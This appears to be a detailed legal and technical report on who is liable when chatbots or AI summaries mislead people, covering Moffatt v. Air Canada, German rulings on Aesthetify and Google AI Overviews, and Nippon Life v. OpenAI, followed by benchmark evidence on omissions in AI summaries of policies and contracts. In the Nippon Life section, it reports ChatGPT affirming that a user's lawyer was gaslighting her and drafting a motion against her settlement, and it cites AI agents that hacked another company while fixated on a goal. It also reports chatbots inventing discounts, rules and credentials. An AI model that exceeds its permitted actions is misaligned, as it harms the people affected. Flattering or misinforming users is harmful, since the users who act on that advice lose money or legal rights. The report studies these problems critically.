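The airline's best argument was that Moffatt should not have relied on the chatbot's reply, because the correct page was one click away. Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another or know which part to trust. He was right on these facts, because the link was attached to the name of the fare and looked like further reading, and the reply already gave a deadline and a form. A link with the text "apply before you travel" would have given Moffatt a reason to stop and check.

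Other courts may expect more of the reader than the tribunal in Moffatt did. Emily DeRogatis, for example, lost her claim against the pension fund because its booklet was clear. But she and her husband had months to read it, while Moffatt flew the next day.

### How the award adds up

Rivers compared what Moffatt paid with what the same flights would have cost at $380 each plus taxes and charges. With the addition corrected, the figures are:

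| Flight | Paid | With the bereavement fare |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | $794.98 | $464.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver | $845.38 | $505.25 |
| Total | $1,640.36 | $969.48 |

The difference is $670.88. The tribunal awarded $650.88 because it made two $10 errors, both in the airline's favour. Interest of $36.14 and $125 in tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

Moffatt had asked for $880, assuming that $380 included taxes. Air Canada gave no evidence of the real fare, so Rivers inferred that any evidence it had would not have helped its case. He also refused to deduct a $200 coupon the airline had offered, because Moffatt had not accepted it.

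### Two measures of recovery

Rivers said he was putting Moffatt in the position Moffatt would have been in without the false statement, which is the usual aim of damages for negligent misrepresentation. But his calculation gave Moffatt almost exactly the discount the chatbot had promised, as a remedy based on estoppel would.

The two measures agree only on one assumption about what Moffatt would have done with a correct answer.

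| With a correct answer, Moffatt would have… | Loss from relying on the chatbot | Value of the promised discount |
|---|---|---|
| Applied before flying and received the discount | $670.88 | $670.88 |
| Stayed at home | $1,640.36, less the value of the trip | $670.88 |
| Bought the same tickets at full price | Nothing | $670.88 |

Rivers ruled out the last row by accepting that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. He did not choose between the other two. The first is plausible, since Moffatt was already asking about the discount and the page excluded only requests made after travel. But if Moffatt would have stayed at home, the award is hard to justify. Rivers cited a test that subtracts the market value of a purchase from its price, and the market value of a last-minute seat was presumably what other passengers paid for one. On that basis, Moffatt lost nothing.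 Rivers instead used $380 as the market value, but that was a bereavement fare unavailable to the general public.

The choice of measure matters more when a chatbot promises something extravagant. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* cites a Reddit post from February 2026 about a chatbot that made up an 80% discount for a customer, who then placed an order for more than £8,000. If the business cancels the order and refunds any payment, the customer has lost little by relying on the chatbot, whereas honouring the discount would cost the business thousands. The article relies on apparent authority to argue that a business should stand behind what its chatbot tells customers. That seems too generous to a customer who must have suspected a mistake.

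### The contract that nobody produced

Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document that sets its terms of carriage, but it did not give the tribunal the relevant part. Rivers therefore held that it had not proved a contractual defence. The page that contradicted the chatbot was only another description of the airline's policy, so *Moffatt* involved a conflict between two summaries. The tribunal did not decide whether the binding tariff could have defeated the claim.

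In the same email exchange, Kelvin Low wondered whether the missing terms included an entire agreement clause, which limits a contract to its written terms, and whether such a clause would be enforceable against a consumer. An insurer sued by the homeowner with the leaking pipe would certainly produce the policy, so the court would have to answer that question.

The decision has other limits. McKeen (2024) points out in *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me* that the tribunal's small claims go up to $5,000. An employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Moffatt could enforce the order through the provincial court, but other judges do not have to follow the tribunal's reasoning. Steve Hedley, who started the email exchange, called the ruling "a low-level decision" that analyzed the problem rather superficially.

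### A German court and the beauty clinic

A higher court in Germany reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. The beauty company Aesthetify had a chatbot on its website that described its managing directors, two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. In further answers, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments". Neither doctor has a specialist qualification, and the last two titles do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued under unfair competition law.

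Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside company had built it, and that its source material contained no false claims about the doctors. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held that the answers were the company's own conduct because Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could control it. The company had shown that control after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court added that Aesthetify should have foreseen a question about its doctors' qualifications, because people considering cosmetic surgery care about them. It did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

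Aesthetify also argued that people know AI makes mistakes and would look at the doctors' accurate profiles on the site. The court replied, without citing evidence, that many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they think machines make fewer errors than people. It argued more convincingly that a company would hardly install a chatbot it expected customers to distrust.

The court prohibited the statements and awarded the association €260 in costs. It did not have to find that any patient had relied on the chatbot, so the ruling does not settle what a misled patient could recover. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

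DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable for their chatbots' statements. The article reports that the court held the two doctors liable, but the judgment is against their company.

### Regulators and legislators

DLA Piper found no similar US decision as of June 2026. But a California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". They can still present evidence of comparative fault, which is the injured person's share of the blame. An airline in California could argue that a customer should have followed the link, and ask for a smaller award.

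Britain's competition and consumer regulator, the CMA, states in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company supplies the agent. The duty not to mislead covers omissions as well as false statements, so it would apply to a chatbot that never mentioned the deadline for a bereavement fare. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

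Companies sometimes correct a chatbot's mistake without legal action. In April 2025, a support bot at Cursor, which makes AI coding software, told a developer that each subscription now covered only one device. PYMNTS reports that the bot had invented the rule and that a co-founder, Michael Truell, disowned it on Reddit. Cursor could easily correct the error because its real terms were more generous. But a customer who had already paid for a second subscription because of the bot's answer would still have lost money by relying on it.

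### Whether a warning changed the result

*Moffatt* does not mention any warning about the chatbot's accuracy. Aesthetify relied on what people generally know about AI, and the judgment in its case does not describe a notice beside the answers. So neither case shows how much a clear warning would have helped the company.

Warnings did help the provider in a Chinese case. A user asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it gave wrong information about a campus. It then promised to pay 100,000 yuan if its answer was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The court held that the promise did not express the provider's intention and that the user could not reasonably rely on it. It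 also found that the provider had taken reasonable care, partly because it displayed prominent notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface.

Liang concludes in *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* that clear warnings are essential for AI providers. But the warnings probably did not decide the Hangzhou case, because the user had suffered no actual harm and the court found other evidence of care, such as the provider's technical safeguards. The court also stressed that a general-purpose provider can't check answers on every subject. An airline's chatbot answers questions about the airline's own rules, and the airline can test its answers against them, so the same warning should protect the airline less.

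## Summaries made by an outsider or by the reader's own tool

Air Canada could have checked its chatbot against its own fare rules. Search engines and general-purpose chatbots also explain fares, insurance policies and leases, but the companies behind them owe nothing under those documents. If the homeowner with the leaking pipe had read "water damage is covered" in a search result, the insurer would not have made that statement.

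Without a statement from the insurer, the owner has no basis for arguing estoppel, reformation or apparent authority. The policy's terms still apply, and the owner can seek the missing $20,000 only from the maker of the summary.

An insurer can bring itself back into the dispute by confirming to the owner that a summary is right, because it then makes the statement its own. A generated reading might also help show what unclear wording means. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), Judge Kevin Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit suggested that AI models could help courts find a word's ordinary meaning. The question there was whether "landscaping" includes installing a trampoline. A generated reading would not help an owner whose policy plainly excludes slow leaks.

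### Google's answer about two publishers

On January 20, 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24 and the word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. An AI Overview, a generated answer, appeared above the links. It began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It included claims that the shop tricked customers into subscriptions, demanded money from people who had already paid and often changed its name. It also falsely linked the shop to other companies.

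The shop belongs to a Munich publishing house. The house and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so their lawyers used its online form. Eight days later, a search still produced a similar text. The publishers sought an injunction from a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), which granted most of their request on May 28.

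German law treats a search engine that only lists other people's pages as an indirect contributor to any harm they cause, as Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains. It is liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. A company that makes a statement itself is directly liable. The Munich court gave three reasons for treating the overview as Google's own statement:

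1. The overview presented the search results in new words and under its own headings, including one for advice on what to do. Google had introduced the AI and was the only party with influence over its algorithms.
2. Some of the claims appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source listed, an article by a law firm, did not mention the publishers. The court gave this reason the most weight.
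3. The publishers could not sue the linked websites over claims the websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would be responsible for a false claim that took some investigation to disprove.

Google relied on decisions by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that search engines do not have to check the pages they list. That court had reasoned that people could not use the internet without search engines, and that a search engine has no contact with the people who write the pages. The Munich court answered that people can find what they need through ordinary links, and that Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. It left open whether Google must make that comparison before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained twice.

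### "Users can check the links"

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German press law already applies this rule to headlines, because many people read only the front page. The overview was also self-contained, with no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if readers had to check every link.

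This reasoning protects the publishers better than it would protect a reader. A company cannot control whether strangers check what they read about it, so the strangers' carelessness should not count against the company. A homeowner who cancels a policy because of an AI overview could have opened the link first, and a court would consider that when deciding whether relying on the overview was reasonable.

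### What the court ordered

The court prohibited Google from repeating eight statements about the publishing house and seven about the subsidiary, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The order is not limited to Germany. The court awarded no damages and did not have to find Google at fault. Google pointed out that the original text no longer appeared, but the court thought the algorithms might produce it again.

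The publishers lost on two statements. One was that they worked with a debt collector, which the court did not consider damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other was that they sold subscriptions by dubious means. Neither overview contained that statement, although readers might have inferred it. Under German law, a court can prohibit an implied claim only if the text forces the conclusion on the reader. Material omissions often mislead through weaker inferences. For example, someone who reads "water damage is covered" may assume that this includes slow leaks, although the text doesn't force that conclusion.

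### The Berlin perfume case

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected an application about the same feature. A perfume company objected that AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chat-style search, named cheap imitations of its trademarked perfumes and linked to the sellers. Under EU law, a company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. The court held that Google had not done so, because it neither steered the content of the texts nor gave the impression that they were part of its own marketing.

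The two courts' views on control are hard to reconcile. The Munich court held Google responsible partly because it alone could influence the algorithms, while the Berlin court found it not liable partly because it did not direct what the texts contained. Each view is partly right, since Google designs the system but doesn't choose the sentences. The outcomes are easier to reconcile, because trademark law addresses a narrower question and the Berlin overviews summarized comparisons from other websites, while the Munich overviews contained invented connections.

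Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling, according to The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview*. Google told the publication that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", not how AI Overviews work in general. No appeal decision is known as of early December 2026. A Frankfurt case may also be somewhat encouraging for Google. According to PPC Land, a court there accepted in September 2025 that a false overview could be unlawful, but dismissed a surgeon's suit because the overview was not false.

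### What the German rulings leave open for readers

The Munich publishers brought a defamation-type claim over statements about themselves, and the Berlin case was mainly a trademark claim. Nobody in either case had lost money by relying on a summary.

A misled reader could use the Munich reasoning to answer the argument that Google merely passes on what others have written, but would still need a right to compensation. The publishers relied on section 823(1) of Germany's Civil Code, which protects interests such as health and property. Courts have extended it to a company's reputation, but it doesn't cover purely financial loss. Under section 675(2), someone who gives advice doesn't have to compensate a person who follows it unless a contract, a tort or another law makes them liable. A German homeowner misled by an overview would therefore probably need a contract with Google that covered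 the accuracy of its answers, and a free search is a weak basis for one.

A US reader would face a different obstacle, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for information that someone else provided. If a US court agreed with the Munich court that an overview is Google's own statement, the Section 230 defense should fail. The reader would still have to prove negligent misrepresentation or another claim.

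### A tenant pastes in a lease

Suppose a US tenant pays $2,000 a month in rent and wants to move out eight months before her lease ends. A clause on page 3 lets her leave early with 60 days' notice, but another on page 11 charges a fee of two months' rent for doing so. She pastes the whole lease into a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether she can leave early. It replies, "Yes, with 60 days' notice," and doesn't mention the fee.

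She gives notice and moves to an apartment that costs $200 a month less. The landlord then charges her $4,000. She would have stayed if she had known about the fee, so her reliance loss is $4,000 minus the $1,600 she saves on rent, or $2,400. The landlord did not know about the chatbot and can keep the fee.

### The provider's terms of use

Providers write their terms of use with such users in mind. Under OpenAI's US consumer terms of December 2024, users agreed not to treat ChatGPT's output as their sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. The terms also capped OpenAI's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. If the tenant had used ChatGPT under those terms, she could have recovered at most $100 as a free user, or $240, a tenth of her loss, if she had paid $20 a month for the previous 12 months.

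The warning, like the one under an insurer's chatbot answer, mainly affects whether her reliance was reasonable. The cap applies even if her reliance was reasonable. US courts often enforce such caps for ordinary carelessness, though many refuse to if the company committed fraud or was grossly negligent. EU consumer law lets courts disregard unfair terms, so a European tenant would have a better chance of avoiding the cap.

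### Negligent misrepresentation under section 552

The tenant's most natural claim is negligent misrepresentation. Many US courts follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that binds a court only once that court adopts it. Under section 552, a business that carelessly supplies false information "for the guidance of others in their business transactions" is liable for financial loss caused by justifiable reliance on that information.

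| Requirement | The tenant's argument | The provider's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| The provider supplied the information in the course of its business | It sells subscriptions to the chatbot | It would probably concede this |
| The information was false | Leaving out the fee made a true sentence misleading | The sentence was accurate |
| The information was for guidance in a business transaction | She asked so that she could decide whether to end a lease | The rule is for people such as investors and lenders, not private tenants |
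| The provider did not use reasonable care or competence | A competent adviser would have mentioned the fee | It tested the model and cannot check every answer |
| Her reliance was justifiable | She used the chatbot because the lease was hard to read | She had the lease, and the terms warned her to check |

Section 552 also limits who can sue. The supplier must have intended to guide the person who suffered the loss, or a limited group that includes them, or known that someone else would pass the information on to them. A similar limit applies to the transaction. These limits protect, for example, an accountant whose audit report reaches thousands of unknown investors. They are a serious problem for a reader of an AI Overview, which Google may show to anyone who enters a similar search. The tenant is in a better position because the chatbot wrote its answer for one person about a particular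 lease.

A provider might cite *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), in which a subscriber to a computerized news service lost money on an investment. He had relied on a report that did not make clear its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York court rejected his claim, partly because his relationship with Dow Jones was no closer than a newspaper reader's with the newspaper. The tenant can answer that Dow Jones did not write its report in response to a question from the subscriber or base it on the subscriber's documents.

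Justifiable reliance is probably the tenant's biggest problem. She had the whole lease and could have searched it for the word "fee", whereas Sherri Fittro never had her employer's master policy. The tenant would have a stronger case if the fee resulted from several clauses that a layperson could not easily put together. If the fee were in an addendum that she had not pasted in, the provider could also argue that the chatbot had summarized everything it received. She might reply that a careful adviser would have asked whether the lease had any other pages.

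If she did win, she would normally recover her reliance loss of $2,400, which the cap could then reduce to $240.

### The revised EU Product Liability Directive

In the EU, someone harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that its maker was careless. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 extends this rule to software, including AI systems, and prevents makers from excluding their liability by contract. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026.

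Under the directive, a European tenant with the same kind of lease would not have to prove carelessness or worry about a liability cap. But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data. According to its preamble, pure economic loss does not by itself lead to liability, so she could not recover the fee under it. She might have a claim if the chatbot had wrongly told her she could leave the heating off all winter, and a frozen pipe had then burst and ruined her furniture. Even then, the provider could argue that a wrong sentence is information, which the preamble does not count as a product, and not a defect in the software.

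The Commission also proposed a directive that would have made fault easier to prove in some claims over AI, but abandoned it in 2025. The tenant would therefore have to rely mainly on national contract and tort law.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life filed one of the first US lawsuits over a general-purpose chatbot's help with a legal dispute. Its complaint (Nippon Life, 2026) concerns Graciela Dela Torre, who had disability insurance through her employer. Nippon Life stopped her benefits in 2021, and she sued. In January 2024 she settled, gave up all further claims and received a payment.

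A year later she wanted to reopen the case. Her lawyer replied that the settlement made this impossible. According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said he was. She dismissed her lawyers and filed a ChatGPT-drafted motion to reopen the case. The judge denied it in February 2025, but she went on to submit dozens of filings in that case and a new one, and cited a court decision that does not exist.

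Nippon Life is suing OpenAI for interfering with the settlement agreement, aiding an abuse of the legal process, and practicing law without a license. It seeks $300,000 for its costs and $10 million in punitive damages. It did not sue for negligent misrepresentation, a claim that would fit its case poorly because it never relied on ChatGPT's answers.

In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that users agree not to rely on its output in place of professional advice, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*. That agreement would matter more if Dela Torre were suing, because Nippon Life never accepted ChatGPT's terms in those conversations.

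Nippon Life's own timeline weakens its interference claim. Four days before she allegedly turned to ChatGPT, Dela Torre had told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, so OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT did not give her the idea. Nippon Life can reply that she acted on it only after ChatGPT encouraged her and drafted the motion.

The claim also requires OpenAI to have known about the settlement. Nippon Life alleges that it did, because Dela Torre had described the agreement to ChatGPT. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that ChatGPT predicts words and cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent. Nippon Life replies that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that OpenAI showed its intent in how it trained the model. Nippon Life also cites OpenAI's account of AI agents that hacked another company, which described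 the agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

The dispute over knowledge could matter to the tenant too, because liability under section 552 depends partly on what the supplier of the information knew or intended. If typing an agreement's details into ChatGPT is enough to inform OpenAI, she could argue that her chatbot's provider knew she was deciding whether to end her lease. Otherwise, the provider could argue that it didn't know about her decision.

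The licensing claim could affect far more people. The complaint cites Illinois decisions that define the practice of law broadly enough to include legal advice to clients, and it seeks an order barring OpenAI from practicing law in the state. If the court agreed that ChatGPT's help counts as legal practice, OpenAI might have to stop ChatGPT from answering questions about a particular lease. That would spare some tenants a wrong answer but leave others who can't afford a lawyer without any answer. The case was still pending on October 9, 2026, and no ruling on OpenAI's motion is known as of early December.

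## How accurately AI models summarize contracts and policies

Whether a provider took reasonable care, and whether a reader was right to trust an answer, depends partly on how often generated summaries are wrong. Researchers have measured many related skills, but no known published study has run the most direct test, which would be to give a strong current model a complete policy and count the errors that would change what a reader does.

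### Why these documents are hard to condense

The meaning of a sentence in a policy often depends on other pages. A term may be defined long before the clause that uses it, or it may have two meanings, as "benefit period" does in the DeRogatis health fund's booklet. A summary that alternates between two words for the same thing leaves the reader unsure whether their meanings differ. Beauchemin and colleagues count this inconsistent wording as a separate type of error.

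Cross-references can spread the answer to one question over several sections. *From Policy to Logic for Efficient and Interpretable Coverage Assessment* (2026) reproduces a health plan's section on diabetes. Insulin pumps are subject to all the conditions in the plan's section on durable medical equipment, while syringes and test strips come under a separate drug rider. A model given only the diabetes section could summarize it perfectly and still omit every condition on the pump.

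Exceptions to exclusions reverse the answer, sometimes more than once. The endorsement to the water-damage policy does this for hidden slow leaks.

An endorsement also changes text that comes before it. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) found in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* that models follow the order of the source more closely than human writers do. The study did not test insurance policies, but a policy summary that follows the source order could put an exclusion in the first paragraph and the endorsement that partly cancels it in the last.

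Whether a policy covers a claim can depend on the facts of the claim, and a summary written before anyone knows those facts can only state the policy's condition. *Thomson* (2026), a paper about further training of frontier models, describes a test question from LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks. In the question, a policy covers missed work due to injuries "that occur under regular working conditions", and a repair technician falls off a ladder. Crowd workers voted on whether such claims were covered, and if they disagreed strongly, the correct answer became "it's ambiguous".

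### Precision and coverage

Two scores describe how accurate a summary is:

- **Precision** = claims in the summary that the document supports ÷ all claims in the summary
- **Coverage** = material terms that the summary conveys ÷ all material terms in the document

A faithful summary has a precision of 100%. Many researchers call the second score "recall" or "completeness".

Four terms of the water-damage policy matter to the owner who is thinking of cancelling the separate leak policy. The water-damage policy covers sudden and accidental water damage. It excludes gradual leaks, except those the owner could not have noticed, for which it pays at most $10,000.

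| Summary | Precision | Coverage | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "The policy covers sudden and accidental water damage, such as a burst pipe." | 2 of 2 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | The owner may not realize that slow leaks are different, and cancels |
| B. "The policy covers sudden and accidental water damage. It excludes gradual leaks, except hidden ones that you could not have noticed." | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) | The owner cancels, because hidden leaks seem to be fully covered |
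| C. "The policy covers sudden and accidental water damage. It excludes gradual leaks, except that it pays up to $10,000 for hidden ones that you could not have noticed. It also pays for a hotel during repairs." | 4 of 5 (80%) | 4 of 4 (100%) | The owner keeps the leak policy, but may later have to pay a hotel bill |

Summary B has perfect precision and fairly high coverage, yet it leaves the owner $20,000 short. Summary C is the best of the three for this decision, even though it contains an invented benefit. Researchers often combine precision and coverage into their harmonic mean, called F1. It is 40% for A, 86% for B and 89% for C, so the small difference between B and C reflects almost none of the owner's loss.

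The coverage formula counts every term equally, although the limit matters far more to this owner than the other terms do. The precision score depends on how the scorer divides the text into claims. If the scorer treats the exception and its limit as one claim, C's precision falls from 80% to 75%.

Neither score measures emphasis. A summary gets credit for conveying a limit even if it puts that limit in a closing footnote, although the Labor Department's rule on summary plan descriptions would not let an administrator play it down that way.

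### How automated scoring works

Few researchers can afford to have experts read thousands of summaries, so they use models to score them. Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used a common method to score summaries of clinical trials:

1. Split the summary into claims. Williams used whole sentences, and other researchers use smaller statements.
2. Pair each claim with the source, and have a model estimate the probability that the source entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the source is.
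3. Average the probabilities, or count the claims above a cut-off. With Williams's cut-off of 0.5, a summary in which eight of ten sentences pass scores 0.8.

Each claim in Summary B would pass, and the missing $10,000 limit would not affect the score.

Human graders who follow their instructions may also overlook missing details. The grading rules in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) count a sentence as consistent with the source even if it omits "one, some or all" of the specific details or uses broader terms. These rules are sensible for news articles, but they mean that dropping a limit or condition from a policy summary may not lower its score.

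*INSEva* (2025), a Chinese insurance benchmark, measures coverage by having a model split the correct answer into up to 20 statements and check whether each one appears in the response.

This works only if the list of statements is right. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections of medical consultations. Researchers often treat these notes as the correct answer, but every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Two models that graded how serious each detail was agreed little more often than chance until the researchers gave them a written rubric. Someone listing a policy's material terms would probably need a rubric too.

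An AI judge asked what a summary is missing, without a list of facts to check for, is likely to overlook omissions. Fox and colleagues tested this kind of judge on 500 pairs of medical notes, each containing a correct note and a copy with one error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the pair apart when the error was something added or altered, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Having the judge list the facts first and then look for each one helped, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, along with 6% of the correct ones.

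There is no known equivalent test on insurance policies, but the result should apply to them to some extent. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a review tool that shows people unsupported claims and possible omissions.

### A taxonomy of errors

Researchers also identify errors other than contradictions, omissions and invented terms. Williams's six categories include selective reporting, in which each statement may be true but the selection favors good news. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a study of how models handle Korean court decisions, includes the category "directionally correct, materially incomplete", which fits Summary B well.

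The table lists these errors with the basic ones and shows which score should fall when a summary of the water-damage policy contains each.

| Error | Example | Score that falls |
|---|---|---|
| Altered term | "The policy pays up to $100,000 for hidden leaks" | Both |
| Invented term | "The policy pays for a hotel during repairs" | Precision |
| Dropped qualifier | "The policy pays up to $10,000 for slow leaks", without the condition that the owner could not have noticed them | Coverage, and precision if the grader is strict |
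| Missing exception | "The policy excludes gradual leaks", without the endorsement | Coverage, and precision if the grader has the endorsement |
| Missing term | Summary A | Coverage |
| Selective reporting | A list of every benefit and no exclusions | Coverage |
| Inconsistent wording | "Hidden leak" in one sentence and "slow leak" in the next, for the same thing | Often neither |

Dropped qualifiers are particularly hard to notice because the rest of the sentence matches the source. Their consequences also vary widely. If a summary omits "hidden", the owner may expect payment for a leak that was visible for months, but omitting "such as a burst pipe" makes almost no difference to the owner.

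Most scoring does not separate serious errors from minor ones. Beauchemin and colleagues had their law students place each rewritten clause in one of three broad grades and then take off a point for each error. Within a grade, leaving out the maximum payment lowered the score by as much as using an inconsistent word. The students also saw each clause in isolation, so they could not have noticed if an endorsement changed it.

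### Insurance claims: good on single rules, worse on whole cases

*InsClaimBench* (2026) provides the closest evidence on coverage decisions. It tests whether models can decide claims, not summarize policies, but a chatbot that answers "would my leak be covered?" does much the same task.

The researchers broke down policy terms, insurance laws and expert knowledge into rules that are either true or false for a given claim, such as "the expense falls under a contractual exclusion." GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, then wrote 3,780 claim files for car, property and health insurance. Six models judged the files, and four claims experts judged about a tenth of them.

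| What the model or expert got right | GPT-5.6 Sol | Range of the six models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single rule | 95.5% | 87.1–95.5% | 94.0% |
| Every rule in a claim | 36.9% | 14.7–36.9% | 92.5% |
| Whether to pay | 80.1% | 74.2–80.2% | 96.8% |
| Whether to pay, and how much | 69.7% | 47.5–73.2% | 96.3% (amount only) |

Most of the drop from the first row to the second comes from errors accumulating across rules. A claim involves about 23 rules on average, and a model that gets each one right 95.5% of the time, independently of the others, gets all 23 right about 35% of the time. Similarly, a long summary with 23 statements that are each 95.5% likely to be correct will probably contain at least one error.

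Some of the experts' advantage may not be real. They always had the text of the rules, while the models had it only when judging single rules and decided on payment from the claim file alone. The experts' 92.5% for whole claims is also hard to reconcile with their 94% for single rules. Both can be true only if the experts got around four-fifths of the rules wrong in the few claims where they made a mistake.

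GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on the property rule about exclusions, which it got wrong in 44% of cases. That is worrying for summaries of home policies, because readers need the exclusions most. The models often reached the right decision despite getting rules wrong. In 48% of all claims, GPT-5.6 Sol was right about payment but wrong about at least one rule. A claims department might tolerate that, but a policyholder who is given the wrong rule in an explanation could act on it.

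The researchers also changed selected facts in a claim to see whether the models would change their answers. They grouped the rules into three broader questions, such as whether the loss falls within the cover. When the changed facts should have reversed the answer to one of these questions, the models failed to reverse it in 29% to 40% of the cases they had originally got right. This matters for readers with unusual circumstances, such as a homeowner with an endorsement that most people don't have.

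GPT-5.6 Sol was judging claims it had written itself, but this doesn't seem to have distorted the results. When the researchers had a DeepSeek model write the files instead, accuracy in deciding whether to pay changed by at most about one percentage point. The bigger limitation is that the files are synthetic. Real files have missing pages and conflicting evidence, so the models might do worse on them. However, OpenAI and its competitors have since released stronger models, for which no results are known.

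### A policy with six layers

Another experiment tested exceptions to exclusions directly. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, wrote a construction policy modelled on clauses from the London insurance market. Its rules on defects work like this:

1. The policy never pays to fix the defective part.
2. It pays for damage that the failure causes to other property.
3. It does not pay for damage that workers do just to reach the defect.
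4. On projects worth at least £100 million, it does pay for that damage.
5. It still doesn't pay if the defect was in the design.
6. On projects worth at least £500 million, it pays even then.

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 56 of 58 questions about this policy correctly. By April, with more questions added, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each answered all 74 correctly. OpenAI had not announced a new version of GPT-5.4 in between. An insurer that tests its chatbot once therefore can't assume the result will still hold a month later, although in this case accuracy improved.

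The researchers then wrote 20 harder questions. GPT-5.4 answered them all correctly when set to reason before answering. At its default setting, with no extended reasoning, it got 19 right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also got 19, and Opus 4.7 got 18. All three models wrongly answered that a claim on a £200 million project was covered. The fourth rule seemed to restore cover because of the project's value, but the claim had already failed an earlier condition.

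A summary makes roughly the same mistake when it mentions a generous endorsement but omits the condition for using it. The test is too small to rank the models, and the questions were deliberately difficult. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, whose rule-based system competes with the models and scored 100% in the tests. The main author, who is not a lawyer, wrote the insurance questions, and no insurance professional checked them.

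### Omissions in longer legal documents

When models summarize long legal documents, they seem to omit information more often than they invent it. *GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) compared 12 models' summaries of 100 US civil rights lawsuits with summaries by legal experts, using a checklist of 26 items such as the filing date, the parties and any settlement. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 66.6% for precision and 55.3% for coverage, even though its instructions included the checklist. For ten of the 12 models, precision was at least ten points higher than coverage.

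The precision figure understates the models' accuracy because Dou and colleagues compared each summary with the expert's summary instead of the court documents, so a true detail that the expert had left out could count as an error. The coverage figure is more informative. The models did well on simple items such as filing dates and badly on rare ones such as settlements. An unusual endorsement in an insurance policy is also rare, and it can matter more to the policyholder than everything on the first page.

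Processing the documents in pieces and collecting the checklist items along the way raised coverage by an average of 28 points over the top models' summaries. So the models could often find the missing information but left it out when they had to summarize everything at once. They also tended to do worse on longer cases. All 12 models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

Research on contracts has mostly tested whether a model can find clauses. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on 41 kinds of legal risk and measured how often they wrongly answered that the contract had no related clause, which it calls "laziness". The models were less accurate on rare or long clauses. *Thomson* describes a newer test, built from 44 contracts and 3,014 items, in which a model looks for drafting mistakes such as a reference to clause 9.1 that should be to clause 10.1. Its designers made coverage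 the main score because a lawyer can easily dismiss a false alarm but suffers the consequences of a missed error. Missed problems are also worse than false alarms for most readers of a policy summary.

The newest general comparison of models with human writers, by Liu and colleagues, tested five models on five collections of texts, including EU laws. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Crowd workers who didn't know who had written each summary preferred the human one to each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human writers for coherence.

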